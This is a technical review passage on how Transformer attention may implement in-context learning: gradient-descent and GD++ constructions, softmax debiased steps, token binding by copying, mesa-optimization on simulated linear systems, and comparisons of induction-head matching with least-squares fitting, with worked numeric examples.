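These step sizes are fixed in the weights, so they suit only the input distribution seen in training. Zhang and colleagues prove that the trained layer is robust to several kinds of change at test time, but not to a change in the input distribution. Training on contexts with varied input distributions didn't fix this. In their experiments, larger Transformers with nonlinear parts handled such changes better, so the weakness is specific to the single linear layer.

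Mahankali and colleagues also found that the optimal layer still takes one gradient step for a linear model when the training targets come from a nonlinear rule, a deep neural network with random weights. This makes the theorem weaker evidence that Transformers favour gradient descent, because a linear attention layer has very few ways to combine pairs with a query, and one step from zero is the useful one. One could equally describe the output as an average of the targets, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the query, without mentioning learning. Von Oswald and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent for a single layer, but argue that gradient descent is the better description when several layers reduce the same error in turn.

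### Deeper models also change the inputs

If each layer took one plain step, a model with $K$ linear layers would perform like $K$ steps of gradient descent. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments the deeper models did better than that. Besides updating the targets, they transformed every input:

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j - \gamma \sum_i (x_i\cdot x_j)\,x_i .$$

The same attention head can do this, because the required sum differs from the one it already computes only in using inputs as values instead of targets. Von Oswald and colleagues call gradient descent with this addition GD++.

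The transformation speeds up learning by making the curvature of the loss more even across directions. The learning rate must be low enough for the direction in which the loss curves most, so gradient descent makes slow progress in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The transformation changes a curvature of $\lambda$ to $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, which shrinks large values much more than small ones. For contexts of 25 pairs, the researchers report curvatures between about 0.1 and 7.7, and trained models used a $\gamma$ of about 0.1. By this formula, the highest curvature falls to at most 1.5 and the lowest hardly changes, so the ratio between them drops from about 80 to about 16.

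A model that applied the same layer twice matched two steps of GD++ almost perfectly, and averaging its weights with the constructed ones again did not hurt performance. A model with five separate layers also matched GD++ after the researchers tuned a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for each layer. But averaging its weights with the constructed ones no longer worked, so the evidence that this model implements GD++ comes only from its behaviour.

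Ahn and colleagues show that, for any number of linear layers, a combination of GD++ with preconditioning is a critical point of the loss, which is roughly a point where gradient descent would stay. They don't prove that it is the best solution, and they show that the loss can have several critical points. In their experiments, three-layer models with some weights fixed at zero in advance converged to the predicted structure, with a loss close to zero. The later layers took larger steps, which makes sense if the earlier layers had already evened out the curvature.

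The preconditioner reflects the inputs that were typical in training, while the transformation of the inputs depends on the examples in the current context. A deeper model can therefore adjust to unusual inputs in a way that a single linear layer can't.

### Does it survive softmax?

A softmax head with the same query, key and value matrices would not work. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, it weights the targets by about 0.05 and 0.95 and returns their weighted average, 3.9. Rescaling the output could turn this into the right answer, 6, but it wouldn't help with a query of 0, where the head weights both pairs equally and returns 3 instead of 0.

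A second head can remove this unwanted average. Suppose one head multiplies its scores by a small number $\gamma$ and the other by $-\gamma$, and the layer subtracts the second output from the first. With a query of 0, both heads return 3 and the difference is 0. For other queries, the exponential of a small score $s$ is close to $1+s$, so the first head's weight on pair $i$ is roughly

$$\frac{1}{N}\big(1+\gamma\,(x_i-\bar x)\cdot x\big),$$

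where $\bar x$ is the average input. In the second head, $\gamma$ has the opposite sign. If the output matrices multiply the difference by $\mu$, the constant parts cancel and the layer predicts

$$\frac{2\mu\gamma}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big((x_i-\bar x)\cdot x\big)\,y_i .$$

This is a gradient step with learning rate $2\mu\gamma$, except that it first subtracts the average input from each input in the context. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) calls it a debiased step. It is close to an ordinary step only if the inputs average about zero. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) have an average input of 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.4, an ordinary step from zero weights predicts 6 for the input 3, while a debiased step predicts 0.6.

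He and colleagues found that softmax layers learn this arrangement from random starting weights. They trained layers with one or more heads on contexts of 40 pairs, with five-number Gaussian inputs and slightly noisy targets. In the two-head layer, the heads scaled their scores by about 0.13 and −0.13 and their outputs by about 3.5 and −3.5. This amounts to a learning rate of 0.89, close to the theoretical optimum of 0.88. Layers with more heads learned nearly the same predictor, sometimes leaving a head unused. A one-head layer has no second output to subtract, so it learned a similarity-weighted average and had a higher error.

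A gradient step needs small differences between attention scores, whereas copying needs large ones. In the two-head regression layer, scores were typically about 0.3 in magnitude, which leaves attention spread over all 40 pairs. In He and colleagues' theory, the error is lowest as $\gamma$ approaches zero, where the exponential is nearly linear. The proof uses an approximate loss and considers only layers with this paired structure, but the trained weights agree with the theory. When the researchers replaced the exponential with other functions, including $1+Cx$, the layers also learned almost the same step.

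Dividing by the sum of the weights helps when the number of pairs changes. A linear layer trained on contexts of 40 pairs has the factor 1/40 built into its weights, so with 100 pairs its step is 2.5 times too large. In the tests, its error rose once the context exceeded 40 pairs, while the softmax layers kept improving up to 100.

In classification, a single softmax head is enough for an exact result, given a suitable loss. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, consider labels of +1 and −1 and store each example as the product $z_i = y_i x_i$. The temporary model has weights $\theta$ and classifies example $i$ correctly if $\theta\cdot z_i$ is positive. Its loss is the average of $e^{-\theta\cdot z_i}$, a close relative of the usual logistic loss. Dividing the gradient by the loss gives

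$$-\frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)}{\mathcal{L}(\theta)} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{-\theta\cdot z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta\cdot z_j}}\; z_i .$$

The right-hand side is the output of a softmax head with query $-\theta$ and with $z_i$ as both key and value. Adding a multiple of it to $\theta$ is exactly one step of normalised gradient descent. The head attends most to the examples that the temporary model gets most wrong. If $\theta\cdot z_i$ is 2 for one example and −1 for another, the second gets 95% of the attention. With more layers, the direction of $\theta$ approaches the max-margin solution, the boundary that separates the two classes by the widest gap.

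Zhang and Cao also analysed theoretically what happens when one such layer is trained to imitate a step of ordinary gradient descent. The layer learns the normalised version instead, which they take as a sign that Transformers can discover algorithms different from the one they are trained to imitate. A simpler explanation is that a softmax always divides by the sum of its weights, and their analysis shows that training keeps the layer within a family whose useful members all perform normalised steps. Their setup is also further from language modelling than the regression experiments, because the model has a special token that holds $\theta$ and must output $\theta$ rather than a label.

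Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, use the more usual task of predicting the query's label. They show that, for input vectors of length one, a softmax head can perform a gradient step for a model that is linear in a richer set of features, so it can draw curved boundaries between classes. The learning rate depends on the query and is smaller when many examples lie close to it, whereas ordinary gradient descent fits a model without using the query. Changing the step size for each query makes the method partly a way of looking up similar examples, a resemblance that Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge.

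### The target has to be in the token

All these results assume that each token contains both an input and its target, either side by side or multiplied together. Mahankali and colleagues say they combine the two because separate tokens would complicate the analysis. In text, however, an input and its target normally occupy different positions, as "Greece" and "Athens" do.

If each input and its target arrive as separate tokens, the example becomes (1, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 0). The query's scores for the first four tokens are 3, 0, 6 and 0, and their values are 0, 2, 0 and 4. Because no token holds both an input and a target, every score multiplied by its value is zero, and the layer predicts 0 instead of 6. An earlier layer has to combine each input with its target in one position before this layer can take a gradient step.

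## Copying as the step that builds input and target pairs

Von Oswald and colleagues proposed that copying is what brings inputs and targets together for in-context gradient descent. Their argument has four premises:

1. An in-context gradient step needs each input and its target in the same position.
2. Ordinary sequences keep them in separate positions.
3. A first softmax layer learns to join them by copying.
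4. Later layers then take the gradient steps.

Token binding means joining the content of neighbouring tokens in one position. If the argument is right, a previous-token head both forms half of an induction circuit and prepares the data for a learning algorithm.

Nobody disputes that ordinary sequences keep inputs and targets apart, but the other three premises need evidence.

### Learning from separate tokens

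*Theoretical Understanding of In-Context Learning in Shallow Transformers with Unstructured Data* (Xing, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proved that one softmax layer fails at linear regression when inputs and targets arrive as separate tokens. As with linear attention, no token holds both an input and its target, so even with unlimited examples the layer can do no better than predict roughly zero every time. The proof covers layers without position information and with a restricted query-key matrix.

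Some sequences are so regular that a layer can predict them without joined pairs. Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024), in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, studied sequences of vectors in which each entry is a point on a circle that turns by a fixed angle at every step. Each entry has its own angle, and the angles change from sequence to sequence. A linear attention layer can predict the next vector $s_{T+1}$ from the last two:

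$$s_{T+1} = (s_T\,\bar s_{T-1})\,s_T .$$

The entries are complex numbers of length one, the bar denotes the complex conjugate, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The product in brackets is the rotation between the last two vectors. If an entry's angle is 40° in the first of these and 70° in the second, the layer predicts 100°. The layer takes no gradient step and uses only these two vectors from the sequence.

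This works only because the sequences contain no noise. The layer also computes its query at the second-to-last token and attends forward to the last one, which a causal mask would block. Still, the example shows that a model can learn a rule from its context without binding or gradient descent.

Sander and colleagues found the softmax "incompatible with learning" this solution in a test with one entry per token and ten tokens per sequence. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the solution multiplies the last token by the attention score, while softmax attention can only take weighted averages of the values. If so, the same property that makes softmax good at copying a value unchanged prevents it from doing this calculation.

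### The two-layer experiment

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one attention head can join pairs if each token comes with a code for its position. The head's query at each position is the code of the next position, so it attends there and copies the content it finds. Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, now as five separate tokens:

| Position | Own token | Copied from the next position | Result |
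|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | correct pair |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | unwanted pair |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | correct pair |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | unwanted pair |
| 5 | 3 | nothing | query |

The unwanted pairs join a target to the next example's input. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest using a second head to blank them out.

To see whether training finds such a solution, they trained a model with two attention layers on alternating inputs and targets. During training, they measured how sensitive the first layer's output at each position was to small changes in each token. Shortly before the loss fell, the output became highly sensitive to the next token while remaining independent of the others. The loss then dropped to the level of one gradient step, not two, as expected if the first layer joins the pairs and only the second learns from them. Training took about ten times as long as with ready-made pairs, and the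 time varied a lot between random starts.

The joining came before the improvement, which supports the argument. But sensitivity shows only that the next token affects the layer's output, not that the layer copies that token's content intact. The evidence that the second layer takes a gradient step is also weaker here than in the one-layer experiments, where the researchers compared the weights as well as the loss.

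The model failed to train with a linear first layer and needed softmax there. The proof also covers linear attention, so a linear layer can represent the copying step, and the failure was in training. Linear layers have learned to copy in other experiments.

The setup also differs from language-model pretraining. The first layer copies from the next token, which a causal mask would prevent, and the loss covers only the last answer, whereas a language model is trained to predict every token. Von Oswald and colleagues call these results "preliminary findings".

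Pairs can still form under a causal mask if attention copies each input into the position of the target that follows it, as a previous-token head does. Xing and colleagues trained small models with a causal mask, using up to 30 examples per sequence and a loss computed on every answer. Without positional encodings, a model needed both a second layer and the causal mask to learn the task.

Surprisingly, the first layer didn't have to copy precisely. If it spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens, the position of the second target $y_2$ ends up with

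$$\tfrac14 x_1 + \tfrac14 x_2 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac14 y_1 + \tfrac54 y_2 .$$

This blend still links inputs to targets, and the causal mask makes it different at every position. Xing and colleagues proved that a second layer can learn from such blends, but their bound on the error shrinks so slowly that halving its value at 30 examples would take about 810,000 examples. In practice, a model with its first layer fixed to even averaging did almost as well as one with both layers trained.

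Adding position codes improved the predictions considerably. Each target then split its attention about equally between itself and its own input, with almost none on the other tokens. So a later layer can learn from roughly mixed pairs, but accurate copying gives it better data.

Attention can also join pairs without softmax. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, analysed linear attention in which each position code has its own direction, which allows exact copying. They found solutions in which the first of $L$ layers joins the pairs and the other $L-1$ carry out GD++, the variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs. The position weights of their trained models closely matched this structure. Their theorem identifies critical points of the loss, which may not be the best solutions, and their attention has no causal mask.

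### Predicting the next element

In a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) used a setup closer to ordinary pretraining. A mesa-optimizer is an internal optimisation procedure that a model learns during training. The researchers trained Transformers with a causal mask to predict every next element of a sequence. Each sequence came from a simulated system that multiplied the current state by a random matrix and added noise to produce the next state. The matrix changed with every sequence, so memorising it would not help.

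In these sequences, every element after the first is the target for the element before it and the input for the element after it. Suppose the rule is "double it" and the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4. After binding, the positions hold (1, 0), (2, 1) and (4, 2), with each position's own element first and the preceding one second. A linear attention layer can now use the preceding elements as keys, the positions' own elements as values and the current element, 4, as the query. With a learning rate of 0.2, it predicts

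$$0.2\,(4\cdot 1\cdot 2 + 4\cdot 2\cdot 4) = 8 ,$$

which is exactly what a linear model would predict after one gradient step on the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. An induction head's keys and values have the same arrangement.

The models received only the current element at each position, so they had to build the input and target pairs themselves. To test whether they did, the researchers used linear probes, which are linear models trained to recover information from a network's internal vectors. From the first layer's output at position 50, a probe could recover element 49 almost perfectly, but the error rose quickly for earlier elements. In a Transformer with seven softmax layers, the first layer attended only to the current position and the one before it, whatever the data.

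The first layer reached further back when each element showed only part of the system's state. For example, it takes two consecutive photographs of a swinging pendulum to tell which way it is moving. If the state has $n_h$ numbers and each observation has $n_s$, a linear model needs about $n_h/n_s$ consecutive observations to predict the next one. When the researchers trained models on such partly hidden systems, the probes could recover elements 46 to 49 from position 50. This is good evidence that the first layer collects what a later linear fit would need, because a layer that always copied one token back wouldn't change with the task.

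### Replacing softmax after the first layer

If the first layer copies and the later layers take gradient steps, linear attention should be able to replace softmax in the later layers but not in the first, because the copying has to be precise.

Von Oswald and colleagues tested this by replacing one layer at a time. They recorded a softmax layer's outputs, trained a linear attention layer to reproduce them, and put it in the softmax layer's place. When the inputs had enough dimensions, replacing any layer after the first hardly changed the model's loss. Replacing the first layer hurt performance at every input size they tried.

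This result supports the proposed division of labour better than the attention patterns do, because the replacement tests which kind of computation each layer needs. The result also fits the small attention scores that He and colleagues found in softmax layers trained on regression. However, the replacement works less well when the inputs have few dimensions. A layer can also be nearly linear without taking a gradient step, so identifying what the later layers compute requires separate evidence.

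### What the later layers compute

The evidence is clearest for a single linear attention layer. When researchers trained one on ready-made input and target pairs to predict the next element, its weights and loss both matched one gradient step almost exactly.

In deeper models, the causal mask prevents layers from simply repeating this step, so von Oswald and colleagues propose a different algorithm. For a system with one number per element, the best linear rule is

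$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t s_{t+1}s_t}{\sum_t s_t^2},$$

and a single gradient step gives the numerator but can't divide by the denominator. Several layers can approximate the division through repeated multiplication and addition. If the denominator $A$ is 0.5, for example, the sums

$$1,\quad 1+(1-A),\quad 1+(1-A)+(1-A)^2,\;\dots$$

are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, which approach $1/A = 2$. In the full algorithm, each layer adds a term to a similar sum for matrices and so gradually corrects the current element. One gradient step with the corrected element as its query then gives nearly the least-squares prediction. Most of the layers therefore prepare for a gradient step instead of taking one.

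Linear probes found signs of this algorithm in both linear and softmax models. Both the corrected element and the next element became easier to recover with each layer and with longer contexts. The result for the next element is weak evidence, because any model that improves its prediction layer by layer would show it. The result for the corrected element is more specific, though a probe can't show that the model uses the information it recovers.

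The researchers also compared three- and seven-layer softmax Transformers with three and seven steps of the algorithm. They tuned the algorithm for the lowest error, not to imitate the Transformers, yet its error fell with context length in almost the same way as theirs. The layers can't match the steps one-to-one, because the Transformers also use a layer to join each input with its target. Their feed-forward networks may compensate for having one fewer layer to carry out the steps.

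The researchers also built a "mesa-layer", an attention layer that solves the least-squares problem directly. A model with one softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer did better than all the others, including the seven-layer Transformers. Joining pairs and then fitting a linear rule therefore works very well on these tasks, but this result doesn't show that ordinary Transformers do it.

Sander and colleagues found a worse match between layers and gradient descent steps. They gave linear models ready-made input and target pairs, and compared models of one to six layers with the same number of steps. Beyond three layers, gradient descent had an error orders of magnitude lower than the linear models did. But a full Transformer with softmax attention and feed-forward networks did better than gradient descent.

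Full Transformers get better results, which suggests that they use something more powerful than plain gradient steps. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, a 2023 study of causal softmax models with separate input and target tokens, proposes that the models also use the curvature of the loss. "Gradient-based" is therefore a safer description of the later layers than "gradient descent".

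### When training leads to a gradient step

Theory of next-element prediction mostly assumes that the input and target pairs have already formed. Sander and colleagues show that two softmax heads can build the pairs to any precision, with one head attending to the current position and the other to the previous one. They then assume that earlier layers have done this, which they call a strong assumption. Given such pairs, they prove that the best linear layer takes one gradient step from zero, provided the blocks of its weight matrices are restricted to multiples of the identity.

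Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* whether training reaches this solution without the restriction. They also started from ready-made pairs and used the same kind of sequence, in which each entry turns by a fixed angle. They proved that training a linear layer from a suitable starting point leads to one gradient step if the entries of the first vector are independent random numbers with an average of zero. If every sequence starts with a vector of ones, as in Sander and colleagues' proof, training generally does not lead to one gradient step. In simulations of this case, the layer learned something like a preconditioned step.

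Even where training does find the gradient step, the predictions can be poor. With starting values from a normal distribution, the layer's prediction is on average only one fifth of the correct value, however long the context. An entry that starts at $x$ keeps the same size throughout the sequence, so with a long context the layer predicts

$$c\,x^2 \times \text{the correct value},$$

where $c$ depends on the learned step size. Training has to choose one $c$ for all sequences, and the value that minimises the squared error is

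$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^6]} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2},$$

with $\sigma^2$ the variance of the starting values. Since $x^2$ is $\sigma^2$ on average, the prediction averages one fifth of the correct value. Large starting values produce the largest errors, so training favours a small $c$ that suits them.

A longer context solves this problem in ordinary regression because the inputs are independent and their squares average out. It adds no variety in these sequences, where every element is a rotated copy of the first. Zheng and colleagues show that the layer does learn to predict correctly if each starting vector has a single nonzero entry of fixed size.

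The 2025 paper *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* extends the theory to noisy sequences. It bounds the error that deep linear Transformers can reach with suitable weights, but does not show whether training finds those weights. None of these proofs tracks how a model trained on separate tokens learns to form pairs and then use them for a gradient step.

### Wrongly joined pairs

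A first layer that joins every element to the one before it does no harm in a sequence from a simulated system, because every neighbouring pair follows the system's rule. In a list of separate examples, the layer also joins the target of each example to the input of the next, so a list of $n$ examples produces $n-1$ wrong pairs.

Take the examples (1, 2) and (−1, −2), which both follow the rule "double it". As a sequence they become 1, 2, −1, −2, and the model also learns from the pair 2 → −1. The best linear rule is then

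$$\frac{1\cdot 2 + 2\cdot(-1) + (-1)\cdot(-2)}{1^2+2^2+(-1)^2} = \frac13$$

instead of 2.

Von Oswald and colleagues saw the effects of such pairs when they gave regression examples to Transformers trained only on simulated systems. The models learned from the examples without further training, but their error rose before it fell. A least-squares fit to all neighbouring pairs had a similar error curve. With few examples, the fit picks up chance correlations between unrelated vectors. These cancel out as the number of examples grows, but the error still doesn't approach zero. The targets in these tests were as large as the inputs, so wrong pairs contributed about half of the denominator in the least-squares solution. A short calculation shows that plain least squares then ends up with weights half the correct size.

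The models improved considerably when von Oswald and colleagues placed a separator token between examples and trained only that token's vector. A separator keeps each target away from the next input, so the improvement is consistent with wrong pairs causing much of the error. Language models sometimes show a similar early rise in error when given a few examples. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest wrong pairs as one cause, but they tested this explanation only in their small models.

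### Binding in language models

Two studies report that language models bind inputs to their targets, though not always through a first-layer head that copies the previous token. Dong and colleagues used prompts such as "hot → cold, up → down" and measured how much each attention link affected the output. At layer 10, each answer drew mainly on its own pair. At layer 12, the final arrow, where the model produces the next answer, drew on all the earlier answers. This order fits the argument, but it doesn't show what the model computes from the answers.

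*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) provides more direct evidence from prompts in which a label follows each sentence. The researchers changed one sentence, one label or the query, then moved internal activations between the original and altered prompts to find which parts of the model carried the change. About twenty heads in the middle layers read each sentence and write its class into the label token after it, so later heads can use the class as a key and the label as a value.

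These heads bind an input to its target, but they carry over a summary of a whole sentence instead of copying the preceding token. The resulting keys and values would work equally well for a gradient step or for a head that finds the examples most similar to the query and copies their labels.

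## Matching and copying compared with fitting a linear model

An induction head and an in-context learner that fits a linear model can share a first layer that joins each token to the one before it. In the second layer, the induction head copies what followed earlier tokens similar to the current one, while the linear learner fits a single rule to all the pairs and applies it to the current token.

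In their follow-up paper, von Oswald and colleagues compare the two as ways to predict the next element of a sequence $s_1, \dots, s_T$. Matching predicts

$$\hat s_{T+1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \frac{e^{\beta\, s_t\cdot s_T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T-1} e^{\beta\, s_j\cdot s_T}}\; s_{t+1},$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharply the head prefers good matches. At $\beta = 0$ it averages everything, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches pure copying from the best match. Statisticians call this kind of average kernel smoothing, and it goes back to work by Nadaraya and Watson in 1964. The linear learner instead predicts

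$$\hat s_{T+1} = \hat\Phi\, s_T, \qquad \hat\Phi = \arg\min_{\Phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert s_{t+1} - \Phi s_t\rVert^2,$$

usually with a penalty on large weights.

The two formulas look less alike than they are. With $A = \sum_t s_t s_t^{\top}$, and assuming that $A$ has an inverse, the linear prediction is also a weighted sum of the elements that followed earlier ones:

| Method | Weight on $s_{t+1}$ |
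|---|---|
| Matching | $e^{\beta s_t\cdot s_T}$, divided by the sum over all positions |
| One gradient step from zero | $\eta\, s_t\cdot s_T$ |
| Least squares | $s_t^{\top} A^{-1} s_T$ |

### Where the two agree

Suppose each token is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's slot and zeros elsewhere. The dot product of two tokens is then 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. In the sequence "a b a c a b a", the current token is "a", and the three earlier "a"s were followed by "b", "c" and "b".

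One gradient step from zero counts how often each token followed "a", so "b" gets a score of $2\eta$ and "c" gets $\eta$. Since $A$ is now a table of token counts, least squares also divides by the number of earlier "a"s and predicts 2/3 for "b" and 1/3 for "c". A sharp induction head spreads its attention evenly over the three matches and makes the same prediction as least squares.

In the abstract of their first paper, von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads could be a special case of in-context gradient descent. With one-hot tokens, this is true up to the scale of the output. Further gradient steps bring the total of "b" and "c" closer to 1 without changing their proportions. No single learning rate makes the total 1 for every token after one step, since $\eta = 1/3$ works for a token with three earlier occurrences but not for one with two. Softmax attention avoids this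 problem by dividing by the sum of the weights.

The equivalence also means that a model's behaviour on such tokens can't show which description is better. If the model counts successors, calling this matching or learning leads to the same predictions.

Real models only approximate this case, because the vectors of different tokens overlap a little. A sharp softmax suppresses the resulting interference, but a single gradient step does not, and neither does linear attention.

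### Where they part

The two methods can give very different answers when the data are numbers instead of one-hot tokens. The table uses the earlier pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), whose rule is "double it", and shows the weights each method puts on the targets 2 and 4.

| Query | Matching, $\beta=1$: weights | Prediction | Linear fit: weights | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 3.9 | 0.6 and 1.2 | 6 |
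| 1 | 0.27 and 0.73 | 3.5 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 2 |
| −3 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 2.1 | −0.6 and −1.2 | −6 |

For the query 3, matching outputs a weighted average of 2 and 4, so it can't exceed 4 at any $\beta$. The linear fit has no such limit because its weights can be negative and needn't add up to one. Subtracting one softmax head from another also removes the limit, but the result approximates a gradient step, so it no longer counts as matching.

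Matching also handles the query 1 badly. One of the examples has exactly this input, yet matching mostly returns the other example's target, because the query's dot product with 2 is larger than its dot product with 1. The largest dot product identifies the nearest input only if all the inputs have the same length. This holds for one-hot tokens, and roughly for the sequences that von Oswald and colleagues studied, because their random matrices preserve length.

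The two methods agree again when a query repeats an earlier input and the context has few examples. If there are no more pairs than input dimensions, and no input is a linear combination of the others, a linear map can fit every pair exactly. That map returns the stored target for any repeated input, as a sharp induction head does.

In the match-and-copy task of Gonon and colleagues, each sequence has eight vectors of 16 numbers, which gives only seven pairs. A least-squares map would also get the right answer whenever the query equals the matching vector, so the evidence for matching comes from the attention patterns, where the trained induction heads put nearly all their attention on the vector after the match. Gonon and colleagues also point out that matching can solve some regression tasks by copying the output of the most similar example.

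### More dimensions make matching harder

Von Oswald and colleagues compared how well matching and least squares predict sequences of vectors from simulated linear systems. They varied the dimension of the vectors from 4 to 60 and always gave both methods four times as many vectors as dimensions. They tuned $\beta$ for matching and the penalty for least squares. Least squares always had the lower error, which hardly depended on the dimension, while matching got worse as the dimension increased.

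Matching gets worse in higher dimensions because good matches become rare. The closest of 16 random directions in four dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.83 to the query, compared with only about 0.35 for the closest of 240 in 60 dimensions. The matrices in these systems preserve angles, so without noise, the element after the best match is exactly as far from the right answer as the match is from the query. For vectors of length one, copying that element gives a typical squared error of about a third in four dimensions and 1.3 in 60, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

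A lower $\beta$ helps by averaging over many poor matches, but it can't make up for the lack of good ones. Finding a match as close as 0.83 in 60 dimensions would take quadrillions of random examples.

Least squares doesn't need an example near the query, because every pair provides information about the same matrix. For ordinary regression with $N$ independent Gaussian inputs of $n$ numbers each, its average extra error is

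$$\frac{n}{N-n-1}$$

times the variance of the noise. With $N = 4n$, this is 0.36 for four dimensions and 0.34 for 60. Successive elements of a sequence are not independent, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but it shows why the ratio of examples to dimensions matters more than the dimension itself.

Least squares does better in this comparison only because the data are linear. A rule that outputs 1 if two numbers have the same sign and −1 if they don't is not linear. With the inputs (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) as examples, the best linear fit predicts 0 for all four. Matching with $\beta = 3$ gives the right sign every time, with outputs of magnitude about 0.99.

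The comparison is also between two algorithms rather than trained Transformers. It shows that a model would do better on this task by fitting a linear rule, which is a reason to expect training to find that solution. Evidence that trained models do fit one has to come from other experiments, such as replacing their later softmax layers with linear attention. That replacement worked best with many dimensions, where matching does worst.

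A linear fit can handle some curved rules if earlier layers turn the inputs into suitable features. In their first paper, von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves, giving each problem a new amplitude and phase and ten example points. A feed-forward network followed by one linear attention layer made nearly the same predictions as a similar network whose output layer took one gradient step.

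The follow-up found something similar for nonlinear systems. Early layers of the trained Transformers developed features like those that generated the data. Seven steps of the proposed learning algorithm, applied to the true features, gave an error close to that of seven-layer Transformers. Good features can also help matching by bringing inputs with similar targets closer together, so a model's success on a nonlinear task is weak evidence for either account.

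### What trained induction circuits estimate

In text, it often matters how much weight a match gets. If "a b" has occurred only once before, pure counting gives the token that followed it a probability of 1 and every other token 0. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) studied how induction circuits handle such limited evidence in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*. They trained two-layer Transformers on Markov chains in which each token depends on the previous two. Each sequence used a new chain with five possible tokens, and the loss covered only the prediction after the last token.

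They proved that an induction circuit can compute the following estimate for chains that depend on the last $k$ tokens. For each earlier position $s$, let $o_s$ be the number of the $k$ tokens before it that equal the corresponding tokens at the end of the sequence. The probability of token $m$ is then

$$p(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/|V| + \sum_{s:\,x_s=m} e^{\beta o_s}}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_{s} e^{\beta o_s}},$$

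where $|V|$ is the number of possible tokens and the terms with $\kappa$ come from a special token at the start of the sequence. Without a start token, these terms are zero.

If the sequence ends in "a b", a token that followed an earlier "a b" gets a weight of $e^{2\beta}$. A token that followed "c b" or "a c" gets $e^{\beta}$, because one of the two tokens matches in the right place, and a token that followed "c c" gets 1. The matching formula gives these weights when each input is two concatenated one-hot vectors, because the dot product then counts the matches.

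For $k = 1$, the circuit mixes pair counts with single-token counts. After "a b a c a b a", with $\beta = 2$ and no start token, it gives "b" a probability of 0.59, "c" 0.29 and "a" 0.12, although "a" has never followed "a". Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, long used in speech and language research, is a similar mixture with fixed proportions, whereas the circuit's proportions depend on how many good matches the sequence contains.

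Attending to the start token is another way to smooth the counts. D'Angelo and colleagues gave this token a vector that mixes all the tokens evenly, so attention to it adds the same amount to every token's count. A head that otherwise attends only to exact matches can use this to add one to each count. The same sequence then gives 3/6 for "b", 2/6 for "c" and 1/6 for "a".

The researchers first used chains that, like those of Edelman and colleagues, are best predicted by adding one to each count. Trained models with a start token came close to the best possible predictions and attended mainly to exact matches and the start token. Models without a start token also came close, by spreading their attention over partial matches.

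The theory's approximate formula suggests that, without a start token, the attention sharpness $\beta$ should rise from about 2.0 for a sequence of 64 tokens to about 4.4 for one of 1,024. An exact match on both tokens then gets about 59 times the weight of a complete mismatch in the shorter sequence and about 7,200 times in the longer one. A longer text contains more exact matches, so partial matches are less necessary. With $\beta$ fixed at 100, the circuit reduces to pure counting, which predicted poorly on short sequences.

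The experiments also used chains in which contexts with the same most recent token have similar continuations. On these chains, the trained models beat every tested method that adds a fixed amount to each count. A hand-built circuit with two adjustable numbers, one for each preceding token, did as well as the trained models. Training gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than to a match on the older one, as the structure of the chains would suggest. The attention included partial matches even with a start token. A standard Transformer with feed-forward layers developed the same pattern.

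These results are evidence against a simple linear fit to the copied tokens. Such a fit adds a separate contribution from each of the two preceding tokens, so it can't represent a rule that depends on their combination, like the same-sign rule above. With a vocabulary of five tokens, it has 36 free parameters, while a general second-order Markov chain has 100. A model could represent these rules by giving each pair of tokens its own one-hot vector, but a linear fit to those vectors is equivalent to counting how often each token follows each pair.

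Smoothing alone doesn't favour matching over least squares, though, because least squares can also add one to each count if its penalty pulls the fitted matrix towards an even distribution over all tokens. A penalty that pulls it towards zero, as in von Oswald and colleagues' version, makes every probability smaller instead. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) also notes that a single layer of Mamba, a state-space model without attention, can add a constant to each count on Markov chains. The main evidence for an induction circuit is therefore the weights and attention patterns that D'Angelo and colleagues found. They used only synthetic data, and their proof covers a simplified two-layer model.

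### Telling them apart in a given model

Matching, a gradient step and least squares all predict a weighted sum of the targets in the context. An experimenter could therefore measure each weight by changing one target slightly and recording how the prediction changes. A negative weight would rule out a single matching head that copies its values unchanged.

If the model fits a linear rule, reversing the sign of the query should produce negative weights. This is a better test than doubling the query, because many Transformers rescale their vectors before each attention layer, which can hide a change in length but not a change in sign. If the model uses learned nonlinear features, reversing the query may not reverse the prediction, but negative weights would still be evidence against simple matching.

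Repeating an example would help to separate least squares from the other two. Take the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with the query (1, 1), for which all three methods weight the two targets equally. If the context then includes the first example twice, the methods differ:

| Method | Total weight on the repeated example, relative to the other |
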